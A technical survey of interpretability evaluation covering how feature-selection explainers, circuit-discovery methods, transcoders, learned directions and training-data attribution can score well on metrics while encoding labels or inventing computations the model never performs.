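A selector that reveals both c and the copied coin scores −0.33, the best possible. Puli and colleagues prove that the best EVAL-X score always goes to an explanation that doesn't encode, which makes EVAL-X a weak detector. It is not a strong detector, because a selector that always reveals only c also doesn't encode, yet it scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, well below the encoding selector. This matters in practice because people usually want short explanations, and a limit of one coin rules out the best explanation.

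Hsia and colleagues describe their encoding schemes as optimal on EVAL-X. This is compatible with the proof because they measured accuracy and a related ranking score, while the proof is about log-probabilities. If a word makes EVAL-X 51% confident in the right label, the prediction counts as fully correct for accuracy but gets a poor log-probability. The proof also assumes that EVAL-X has learned the true probabilities, and the evaluator-query scheme can exploit any mistakes in what EVAL-X has learned.

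### Adding a penalty for encoding

STRIPE-X, the evaluator that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(E; y | selected values)

The last term is the mutual information between the selector's choice and the label, once the selected values are known. It is zero exactly when the method doesn't encode. Puli and colleagues set α to 20. For the three coins, this gives:

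| What the selector reveals | EVAL-X | Mutual information | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and the copied coin | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Only the copied coin | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

An explanation that doesn't encode can't get a lower STRIPE-X score than one with no information about the label, which scores −0.69 when there are two equally common labels. Any lower score therefore indicates encoding, if the estimates are accurate.

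Puli and colleagues prove that STRIPE-X strongly detects encoding if α is large enough, but how large depends on the explanations being compared. With α fixed at 20, a method that encodes only slightly could still score higher than an uninformative method that doesn't encode.

One test of the evaluators used images in which a coloured patch determined whether the label came from the upper or lower of two animal pictures. An encoding selector, which showed only the relevant animal, scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, ahead of a non-encoding selector that always showed the lower picture and scored −0.61. STRIPE-X reversed this order, giving the encoding selector −0.87 and the non-encoding one −0.61. ROAR scored the encoding selector as highly as the best possible explanation.

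REAL-X also encoded the answer when Puli and colleagues allowed it to select only one patch. On every image, it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour. It had always found the deciding feature in the experiments by Jethani and colleagues, where it could select more features. So training the predictor separately prevents arbitrary codes like the full stop, but doesn't prevent the selector from leaving out the deciding feature when it can select only a few features.

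In another experiment, the researchers asked the language model Llama 3 to judge short reviews and list every word it had relied on. Each review had one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. On more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

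STRIPE-X depends on several learned models, and errors in any of them can distort the score. Puli and colleagues point to a retinal-scan experiment in *Don't be fooled*, where an evaluator scored small selections above the full image. They also note that explaining a model requires running the whole procedure on the model's outputs instead of the true labels.

### Empty rationales in text classifiers

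The full stop also turns up in practice. Liu and colleagues show a positive beer review for which the standard selector and predictor gave "." as the entire rationale. They picked this example by hand, but other work suggests the problem is common. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that most of its selectors ended up with a positional code, picking the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the other. The remedy was to discard any version of the model whose selected positions differed by more than 20% between the classes. This check is easy to run, but it wouldn't catch a code based on which words the selector picks.

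Larger language models can make the problem worse. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared selectors built on BERT, a pretrained language model, with ones built on a much smaller recurrent network. On reviews of beer aroma, the F1 score for overlap with human-marked rationales was 32.0 for BERT and 41.8 for the smaller network. They attribute this to BERT's later layers, which represent the words of a sentence so similarly that they are hard to tell apart.

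They also counted correct predictions whose rationales missed at least 80% of the words that people had marked and contained many punctuation marks and function words such as *of* and *the*. With BERT, 47.7% of test reviews met these criteria when punctuation and function words had to make up at least 30% of the rationale, and 12.4% did when they had to make up at least half. The lower figure is more convincing because function words make up a good part of ordinary English.

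Accuracy, which most papers report first, doesn't reveal any of this. Liu and colleagues look for codes using an attacker, a third network that searches each review for a snippet that the predictor will give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker only has to find a full stop in a negative review. The attacks succeeded very often on standard models. Some successes may have come from real sentiment, since a reviewer who dislikes a beer's aroma can still praise its taste.

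Liu and colleagues then trained the predictor to give both labels equal probability on the attacker's snippets, and the attack success rate fell to around 50%. On hotel reviews about service, the training raised overlap with human-marked rationales from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. Someone choosing between the two models on accuracy would have picked the one with the worse rationales. Overlap with human rationales revealed the difference, but it measures plausibility and requires annotations that most datasets lack.

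### Graph networks that highlight irrelevant nodes

Graph neural networks classify graphs, which are sets of connected nodes, such as the atoms in a molecule. Self-explaining versions use a selector to pick out the nodes that supposedly determine the label. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which the network must decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label. The selector can count the red and blue nodes, then highlight the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. They prove that five existing designs can reach the lowest possible error this way.

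To test whether faithfulness metrics could detect encoding, researchers deliberately trained three explainer designs to hide the label in their choice of features. On sentences from film reviews, the networks learned to highlight a comma or a full stop depending on the label. Across four datasets, accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points compared with normal training. On a digit dataset, one design's accuracy rose from 41.8% to 94.7%, so encoding can make the task easier to learn as well as hide how the network does it.

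Each metric then tried up to 50 altered versions of each graph and rejected the explanation if the prediction didn't respond as it should. All of these explanations were false, so a good metric should reject them. The table gives the range of rejection rates across the three designs:

| How the metric alters the graph | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
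| Removes everything except the highlights | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Removes the highlights | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Replaces the rest with part of another graph | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Removes random connections outside the highlights | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| EST (their new metric) | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

The first two rows are the graph versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and both fail to reject many false explanations. One reason is that a metric may alter the wrong thing. Removing connections has no effect when the label depends only on the number of nodes of each colour. Removing everything except a green node leaves no red or blue nodes. The selector treats this tie as a win for red, so it highlights green again and the prediction stays the same.

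The extension sufficiency test (EST) keeps the highlighted nodes, adds back different parts of the rest of the graph, and rejects the explanation if any combination changes the prediction. With more than 50 attempts, its rejection rate on the hard cases rose to about 65%. High rejection rates alone don't prove much, because a metric that rejected everything would get 100% in this table. Azzolin and colleagues also tested explanations that did contain all the relevant information. EST accepted them, but the metric that swaps in part of another graph wrongly rejected them, which casts doubt on its 99% rejection rates.

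Networks also learned encoding without being deliberately trained to do it, at least when Azzolin and colleagues pushed them towards short explanations. One network classified digits with 86.8% accuracy while highlighting background pixels. EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations, compared with 95.5% for removing random connections. Another network could highlight only 10% of each review sentence, and it highlighted punctuation and common function words. EST rejected 49.5% of these explanations, compared with 14.4% for removing random connections. Other networks gave reasonable explanations under the same pressure, including one that highlighted emotional words in the same sentences.

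Like comprehensiveness and sufficiency, EST gives the top score to an explanation that highlights everything. One network highlighted every word of the review sentences, and EST rejected none of its explanations. EST can detect missing evidence but not unnecessary highlighting, so it also needs a limit on length, even though pressure for short explanations encourages encoding.

Retraining the network can also help reveal a hidden code. Azzolin and colleagues point out that the code is arbitrary, so green could stand for a blue majority in one training run and a red majority in the next. If the same feature stands for opposite labels in two equally accurate networks, it probably isn't evidence for either label. Ordinary variation between runs is a much weaker sign of a code. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* finds that explanations can change considerably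 from run to run simply because they include unnecessary parts.

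## Does a learned circuit show the model's computation or create a new one?

A learned circuit can do either, and you can't tell which from its score. To find a circuit, an optimiser switches off most of a model's internal components and keeps the few that can still do some task. The remaining components may work as they did before. But switching off the rest changes the model, so they may instead reach the right answer through a computation that the full model never performs.

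### Training a mask over the model's parts

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to get small circuits by starting from simpler models. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron connects to just a few others. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark.

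They find the circuit for a task by pruning the model:

1. Every node gets its own trainable number. Nodes are very small, for example one neuron or one channel of an attention head.
2. Nodes with a positive number stay on. The method freezes every other node at its average activation over the training data. The same nodes stay on for every prompt and every position in it.
3. An optimiser adjusts the numbers to minimise task loss + λ × number of nodes kept, where λ is the price of a node. An on-off switch has no slope to follow, so the optimiser borrows the slope of a smooth curve.
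4. The method then looks for the circuit size that just reaches a task loss of 0.15, and rescales the model's final output scores to suit the task.

A loss of 0.15 means the circuit typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.86, which is e^(−0.15). An automatic search also tunes the pruning settings, using 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

At any given loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head in a later layer finds the mark and copies its type.

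Gao and colleagues also checked the circuits in the full model. Switching off only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so the model does need them. A circuit that counts nested brackets provided a better test. It averages a bracket signal over all the text so far, which suggests that a very long list should dilute the signal. The unpruned model did start to fail on long nested lists, and so did similarly capable dense models. The circuit thus predicted a mistake on inputs that played no part in the pruning, which an invented circuit would be unlikely to do. However, they analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity.

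They acknowledge that freezing nodes at their average is an imperfect test. A stricter test gives each excluded node the values it takes on unrelated texts, and their circuits did much worse on it. In defence of averages, they argue that pushing a network into an unusual state should harm its performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible for a randomly chosen set of nodes, but an optimiser compares many sets and keeps the ones that do well, so it will tend to find the rare cases in which the unusual state helps.

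### A circuit for a nonsense task

In February 2026 a researcher repeated the work on models trained on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

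The researcher set excluded nodes to zero rather than to their average because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits. With averages, even the circuit for choosing between *he* and *she* needed about 100 nodes. The problems described next may therefore be milder in the circuits that Gao and colleagues found.

One experiment used a nonsense task as a null control. In the ordinary pronoun task, the model completes texts such as "when Rita went home," with *she*, or with *he* after a male name. In the nonsense version, the correct completion is *when* after a female name and *is* after a male one. There is no reason to expect the full model to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for the ordinary task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

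The parts that detect the name's gender may well belong to the model's own computation, but the link from gender to *is* and *when* must come from the pruning. The difference in size suggests that a 10-node circuit for a real task is harder to get by accident than a 30-node one, though a single nonsense task is weak evidence for setting a threshold. Other researchers had already found that masking alone can make a network with random weights do well on vision tasks.

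The circuits for the real tasks had problems too. To choose a pronoun, the full model uses an attention head that attends from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit kept this head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so the head attended to every word equally. The circuit still worked because the only signals that passed through the head were strong on names and close to zero elsewhere. Anyone reading the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name, although the full model does locate it.

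Some nodes also had different roles in the pruned and full models. One was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full one. Another detected questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. Labels based on the pruned model would be wrong for both nodes in the full model.

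The researcher then tested whether the circuits generalise as the model does. The prompts looked like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with *him*. In every prompt used for pruning, the two people were of opposite sexes. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the pronoun to the first person's sex, which is correct, or by choosing the opposite of the second person's sex. The two rules give different answers when both people are of the same sex. If Jose replaces Mia, the correct rule still gives *him* but the other gives *her*.

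The full model was right 89% of the time on opposite-sex prompts and 81% on same-sex ones, so it mostly follows the correct rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-sex prompts, which means they had learned the wrong rule.

The pruning prompts couldn't separate the two rules, and adding some same-sex prompts would presumably fix this case. But someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour won't know which prompts to add. The 77 circuits also came from the same model, with the same settings and a similar loss, so no one could have told from their scores which ones to trust.

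As a direct check, the researcher switched off each node of the full model in turn and listed the most important ones. Every circuit examined was missing many of them. The missing nodes often had activity that was hard to interpret, and they may only keep the network in its normal range. If so, leaving them out would be a less serious fault.

### The layer-norm loophole

Small circuits may also benefit from layer normalisation, a step that rescales the model's internal signal to a standard size. Suppose that 50 nodes in the full model each add 0.2 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and that everything else in the signal has size 40 at right angles to it. After rescaling, the share pointing to the right answer is

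10 / √(10² + 40²) ≈ 0.24

Now suppose a circuit keeps five of those nodes, for a total of 1, and cuts everything else down to 0.5. The share becomes

1 / √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89

With a tenth of the nodes, the circuit favours the right answer much more strongly, because rescaling amplifies the remaining signal. These numbers are invented, but the researcher did find that pruning shrinks the signal before the last normalisation, which then scales it up more.

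To prevent this amplification, the researcher recorded the scaling factors from the full model and reused them in the pruned one. In the example, the share would drop to about 0.02. Circuits became much larger at a given loss, so the amplification had accounted for much of the earlier circuits' small size. With fixed scaling, circuits from the larger of two models generalised better to same-sex prompts, but those from the smaller model generalised worse. For each model and condition, the researcher searched for good pruning settings only once and used the result in all 100 runs, so luck in that search could explain either outcome.

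Fixing the scaling factors would probably not be enough for Gao and colleagues' method as described, because its last step rescales the output scores, which can also make a weak signal look confident. They say it is unclear whether this step is principled.

### Removing parts at random, or against an adversary

A commenter on the replication, who had seen the same problem in related work, suggested testing a circuit differently, by removing random subsets of the parts outside it, or subsets chosen to do the most damage. A mask that removes thousands of parts at once can remove parts that matter but cancel out. For example, if one part raises the score for *she* by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both changes nothing, so both look unimportant, but removing only one would reveal the mistake.

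Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, and tries to account for each output with as few pieces as possible. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to cheat at this. The pieces can be specialist networks, one for each task and all unrelated to the original model, plus one last piece that makes up the difference from the original weights. These pieces add up exactly, and each task needs only one of them, but they contain no information about how the model works. The cheat fails if the unused pieces must be removable in any combination and by any amount, because half of one specialist mixed with half of the last piece would produce useless outputs.

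Nobody can test every combination. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, therefore tried random ones. Each piece has an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input, and the method keeps a share m of it:

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays in full. A piece with importance 0 can end up anywhere between fully present and fully absent, and the output should stay the same wherever it lands.

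*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that random removal isn't strict enough for a real language model, because an adversary could still find values of r that made the output worse than random. The paper therefore added to the training an adversary that uses gradient ascent to look for the most damaging r. It applied this method to a small language model with 67 million parameters, then looked for the pieces behind individual predictions.

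For the text "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives *her* a probability of 0.586 after *lost*. They pruned the pieces in three ways and measured how the probability held up:

| Removal used during pruning | Pieces kept | Unimportant pieces removed | Random removal | Adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mask only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | not given | not given | below 0.0005 |
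| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit looks excellent by the usual standard because it is tiny, easy to read, and gives the right word a higher probability than the model does. Some of its pieces carry the idea of a woman from *princess* to the next word, and the rest respond to the verb by making a pronoun more likely. But its prediction collapses when an adversary chooses which of the model's other pieces to leave in. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that many of those other pieces matter to the prediction, for instance by suppressing other words.

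The pieces in the small circuit are almost exactly the ones with the strongest influence in the 150-piece circuit, and they also produce *her* for "The lady lost her crown". The small circuit is therefore a fair account of which pieces are enough to produce *her*, but not an accurate one of which pieces the model uses.

Bushnaq and colleagues treat a circuit that outperforms its model as further evidence of unfaithfulness. By that standard, the 150-piece circuit also looks unfaithful, since it raises the probability of *her* from 0.586 to 1.000. This is probably because both circuits were trained to make *her* as probable as possible, which rewards them for being more certain than the model. Gao and colleagues use the same kind of task loss. A loss that measured the distance from the model's own probabilities would remove this incentive, and Bushnaq and colleagues use one when they decompose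 the whole model.

### How strong should the adversary be?

An adversary can also be too strong. Suppose 1,000 idle circuits each nudge an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. The nudges cancel out, and most people would say that the model isn't using these circuits. But an adversary that removes only the downward ones raises the output by 5. That change is just accumulated noise, and doesn't show that the model uses the circuits.

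To prevent this when they evaluate a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same r for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit the quirks of a single text. This does little for a circuit based on a single prompt, like the princess example. Some of the collapse below 0.0005 may therefore come from the adversary exploiting noise, and some of the 150 pieces may be there only to resist the attack. The number of pieces that matter could be well below 150, though it is unlikely to be six.

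The result also depends on how long the adversary searches. Against the full decomposition, the divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this but have no firm rule for how much is enough. They suggest asking whether a decomposition survives the removals someone would want to make in practice, such as deleting a model's knowledge of biology.

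They leave one of their scores out of the training loss. It measures how well the decomposed model predicts text when each piece is kept exactly in proportion to its importance. On this score, the decomposed model does only about as well as the original did after 9.4% of its training. They say they could make the score almost perfect by training on it, but it would then no longer show whether the decomposition had captured more of the model.

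Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same flaw affects a large part of circuit research, wherever researchers train a mask without an adversary. Their published evidence comes from a handful of prompts on one small model. The tests on sparse models also suggest this flaw, but neither those tests nor Gao and colleagues' work checked the sparse circuits against an adversary.

### Comparing a circuit with random connections

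A simpler check is to compare a circuit with random ones of the same size. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy from earlier in a sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should produce D. They found the circuits with an algorithm called ACDC, which tests each connection between components and drops it if the output stays close enough to the full model's without it. ACDC doesn't train a mask. To remove a connection, it replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted prompt, in which the repeated letters are random.

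Every one of the 75 circuits did better than all 100 of the random sets of connections it was compared with. Removing the circuit from the model cut accuracy to zero or almost zero, so its connections also mattered to the full model. But the random comparison is easy to pass, because the random connections didn't have to join up, and a scattered handful will rarely form a path from the input to the output. The circuit for the nonsense pronoun task would almost certainly have passed too.

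The scoring rule made a much bigger difference. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections that the algorithm selected. Some of a circuit's measured accuracy can therefore come from connections that aren't part of it.

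A circuit's score also depends on which signals replace the excluded ones. Replacing them with zeros instead of signals from a corrupted prompt reduced accuracy to near chance in the models with at least 410 million parameters. With average signals, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across the five models. In the replication on sparse models, by contrast, zeros gave the smallest circuits, because the optimiser had selected the nodes to work with zeros.

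Repeated runs also gave different circuits. In the largest model, two circuits found with the same kind of text shared only about 39% of their combined connections. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group of words, such as common or rare words, helped with the other groups 81% to 97% as much as with their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues had expected that common and rare words might need different circuits, and their results at first seemed to confirm this. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the groups were enough for at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

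To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components. The tests distinguished the two rules.

Two circuits can look different even if the method invented neither, because a model often has several routes to the same answer and the algorithm has to pick one. The 77 circuits for *him* and *her* are a more serious problem because they gave opposite answers to new prompts. Running a method several times is most useful if you compare the circuits' behavior on inputs that weren't used to find them, as well as their parts.

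### Transcoders that skip a step

ACDC and learned masks can only remove parts of the model, while a transcoder replaces them with a separate network. This network learns to reproduce what a layer does, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can contribute directly to the output of every later layer. Researchers then trace how the active features influence one another and present the result as the model's circuit.

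A cross-layer transcoder's features can write directly to later layers, so training can favour a circuit that skips steps in the model's computation. For example, a model might register in an early layer that *princess* refers to a woman, then use this in a later layer to choose *her*. The transcoder could instead use one feature that responds to *princess* and writes *her* straight into the later layer's output. The final prediction is the same, but the transcoder needs one active feature instead of two. Because training penalises active features, this shortcut scores better than representing both steps.

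*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that a learned circuit can differ from the model's own computation, using a toy model that computes logical functions in known steps. The transcoders could turn circuits with several steps into sums of single steps, and widely used sparsity penalties encouraged them to do so. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer transcoders and ordinary ones sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. When two accounts conflict, at least one must be incomplete or wrong, but we can't tell which from the conflict alone if we don't already know how the model computes its answer.

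The missing step matters to anyone who wants to change the model. In the princess example, an engineer working from the shortened circuit would not know that editing the model's representation of women could change its choice of pronoun.

Bushnaq and colleagues found another sign that transcoders fit their training objective too closely. They compared transcoders with their own method by how well each preserved the model's predictions for a given number of active parts. Their method was clearly better when each method trained on its usual objective, but not when both trained on the same one. Even then, transcoders did worse than their method when the evaluation differed from the training. So part of the original lead came from the choice of objective, which is easy to miss when a comparison reports only one objective.

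### Finding a direction that works

A model may store an idea in a pattern across many neurons, so that no single part stands for it. Such a pattern is a direction in the space of activations. To find one, researchers often use gradient descent to look for a direction with the right effect. They take the activations h from one prompt and h′ from another, and swap only the component along a unit vector v:

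new h = h + [(h′ − h) · v] v

If swapping the v component between a text about a man and one about a woman changes *his* to *her*, the model seems to store gender in v.

In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how this can fail. Suppose the activation along direction a is −1 for men and +1 for women, but the later layers ignore it. Suppose also that the activation along direction b strongly affects the pronoun but is always 0 on real text. Neither direction connects gender to the pronoun. Swapping activations along a doesn't affect the pronoun, and swapping them along b changes nothing because they are 0 in both texts.

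Now let the optimiser combine them into v = (a + b)/√2. Going from the man to the woman, h′ − h = 2a, and its component along v is 2/√2 = √2. The swap therefore adds √2 × v, so

new h = h + a + b

The difference in a switches on b, which changes the pronoun. The swap works every time, but through a connection that the model never makes on its own. An optimiser rewarded only for successful swaps is not penalised for choosing such a direction.

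Makelov and colleagues also found an example in GPT-2 small, on a task much like the one with Leo and Mia. They removed the part of the learned direction that can't affect later layers. If the direction were genuine, this should have made no difference, but most of its effect disappeared.

Wu and colleagues disputed the diagnosis in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations everyone would accept, and that the examples found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. The disagreement is partly about degree. In the example, b is exactly 0 on every real text, but in a real network it would probably vary a little. If it varies with gender and helps to determine the pronoun, then swapping along v exaggerates a weak but real connection. Measuring how much b varies on ordinary text would be more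 informative than measuring how often the swap succeeds.

A single direction at least limits what the optimiser can do. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues removed that limit by allowing any reversible map, however complicated, between a network's activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a map exists for any network and any algorithm. They then fitted maps to language models with random weights, which can't do the Leo and Mia task. On the full version of that task, swaps made through the map gave the algorithm's predicted result 100% of the time.

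This is possible because a powerful enough map can decode the text, run the algorithm itself and write back activations that lead to the right output, as long as the original activations still contain the whole input in some form. Requiring the map to be linear prevents most of this, but it assumes that models store ideas as directions. A linear map will miss anything stored in a more complicated way, and a more flexible map may appear to find it even in a model that doesn't store it.

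## When is a higher score for tracing outputs to their sources a real gain?

A higher score is a real gain if the method has become better at predicting how the output would change without some of its sources. Those sources may be examples from the training data or passages in the context, which is the text a chatbot receives along with a question. Researchers can check these predictions by retraining the model on less data or rerunning it with fewer passages. The usual score for this, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), is harder to game than insertion and deletion scores, but it can still rise for reasons that have little to do with finding the right sources.

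### Predicting the results of retraining

An attribution to training data gives each training example a score for its effect on one output. The obvious check is to remove one example, retrain the model and see how the output changes. But a single example often matters less than luck in the training run, a problem that *RL-IF* (2026) describes for models that learn by trial and error. LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore uses large random subsets of the training data, often half of it:

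LDS = rank correlation, over random subsets S, between f(S) and the sum of τᵢ for every example i in S

Here τᵢ is the attribution score of example i, and f(S) is the output after training on S alone. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the sums and the measured outputs rank the subsets in the same order, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Researchers average it over many outputs.

Suppose the film review classifier learned from four batches of reviews, and an attribution gives them scores of 0.5 (A), 0.3 (B), 0.1 (C) and 0 (D). With invented results for four subsets:

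| Batches used for training | Sum of scores | Confidence in "positive" after retraining | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.85 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| B and D | 0.3 | 0.70 | 3 | 3 |
| C and D | 0.1 | 0.60 | 4 | 4 |

With M subsets and a difference d between the two ranks of each,

LDS = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (M(M² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / 60 = 0.8

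Insertion and deletion tests add or remove input features in the order the attribution ranks them, so an optimiser can look for fragments that provoke an odd response from the model. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses random subsets of the training data, so the attribution method can't choose them and can only predict the outputs of models trained on them. A model trained on half the data is still an ordinary model, and it receives the whole input rather than a fragment. Giving every training example the same score doesn't raise the LDS, because the scores then add up to the same total for every subset of the same size, and the method predicts the same output for each.

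The version for context passages takes much less compute because it needs no retraining. Researchers remove random passages or words and measure how probable the original answer still is. This version is easier to game, since the model has to respond to a context with many gaps. If the number of removed passages varies, giving every passage the same score could also do better than chance, because the original answer probably becomes more likely the more passages remain.

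### Training on the results of retraining

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, trained an attribution method on the results of real training runs. Their method, AirRep, starts from GTE-Small, a small network that converts texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) so that similar texts get similar numbers. They adapted it in three steps:

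1. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each.
2. They measured how well each resulting model predicted the responses in other examples.
3. They took pairs of subsets and trained AirRep to give a higher score to the one that had produced the better predictions. They skipped pairs with nearly equal results, where noise could have decided the order.

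Putting many pairs in the right order is almost the same as getting a high rank correlation, so AirRep trains on something very close to LDS. As a safeguard, Sun and colleagues evaluated it on data it hadn't trained on. The table gives LDS multiplied by 100. LoGra, the strongest rival, compares gradients, which show how each training example and each test example would change the model's weights.

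| Dataset | GTE-Small before training | LoGra | AirRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 0.9 | 19.8 | 21.1 |
| Alpaca | 1.7 | 12.4 | 22.6 |
| Tulu | 1.1 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| SafeRLHF | 26.8 | 26.8 | 46.1 |
| Average | 7.7 | 18.5 | 26.2 |

AirRep learned to predict the results of new training runs, and it is about 80 times faster than LoGra. But nearly all of its lead comes from Alpaca and SafeRLHF. Part of the lead also comes from how AirRep combines examples. It gives more weight to the examples in a subset that are most relevant to the test example, while LoGra adds up the examples' scores. When Sun and colleagues trained a version that averaged the examples instead, its LDS was 19.8, only slightly above LoGra's. The weighting is useful for predicting a whole subset's effect, but someone who wants to know which examples mattered needs good individual scores.

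The same AirRep network also did about as well as the best gradient methods on Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. AirRep reads only the texts, so it gives the same attribution for every model and can't show where the models differ. It evidently captures what they have in common.

Other tests mostly support the gain. Sun and colleagues used each method to choose 1,000 training examples for each of 66 tasks, then fine-tuned models on them. Training on AirRep's choices worked about as well as training on the gradient methods' choices or on all the data. Another test checks whether the top-ranked training example has the same label as the test example. On SafeRLHF, where the labels are "safe" and "unsafe", accuracy fell from 90.6% for GTE-Small before training to 87.2% for AirRep, even though LDS rose sharply. Sun and colleagues suggest that AirRep's training conversations contained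 nothing harmful to learn from. An example can share a label with the test example without having influenced the output, so the lower accuracy doesn't refute the gain in LDS.

### Learning from a method's own rankings

Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, improve gradient methods without using any retraining results. They noticed that gradients from some parts of a network are far more useful for attribution than others, so they learn a weight wⱼ for each group of parameters. In the simplest case,

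score = sum over groups j of wⱼ × (match between the two examples' gradients in group j)

An optimiser learns the weights by raising the average score of the highest-scoring training examples for each output, relative to the overall size of all the scores. It then picks the top examples again with the new weights and repeats. In effect, this makes the examples that the method initially ranked highest stand out more from the rest.

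This could easily reinforce mistakes, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weights inherit some of the original method's biases. But LDS is a much more independent test here than for AirRep, because the loss contains no retraining results. Li and colleagues also used separate data for training the model, learning the weights and measuring LDS. LDS may still have had some influence, since they tried several losses and kept the one that performed best.

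For a ResNet-18 classifier on ImageNet, the weights raised LDS (again multiplied by 100) from 11.4 to 23.9 for TracIn, a simple gradient method, and from 16.9 to 23.3 for TRAK, a more elaborate one. For image generators, LDS rose in all 20 combinations of method and dataset, though some gains were small.

The gains carried over to finding mislabelled data. Li and colleagues corrupted 10% of the training labels and ranked the examples by how strongly each one influenced the model's output on itself. This influence tends to be high for mislabelled examples. For TRAK on ResNet-18, the score for separating wrong labels from correct ones rose from 59.7 to 67.7, where 50 is chance.

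In another test, they generated pictures from prompts that combined a subject, a style and a background, and measured what percentage of the top ten training images matched the subject. Weights learned on other subjects raised this from 19.4% to 50.6%. The same weights lowered the percentage that matched the style from 61.8% to 30.6%, so the best weights depend on what someone wants to trace.

### Learning which attention heads to use

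For passages in the context, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use the attention weights that a language model computes anyway. The model has many attention heads, and each produces its own set of weights on the earlier words. Averaging them all gives good attributions for some models and poor ones for others. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head:

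score of a source = sum over heads of (coefficient × that head's attention to the source)

AT2 learns its coefficients from 2,000 examples. For each example, it runs the model 32 times, dropping each source with probability one half. It then chooses the coefficients that maximise the correlation between the summed scores and the log-odds of the original answer. Taking log-odds doesn't change the order of the results, so AT2 trains on almost exactly what LDS measures.

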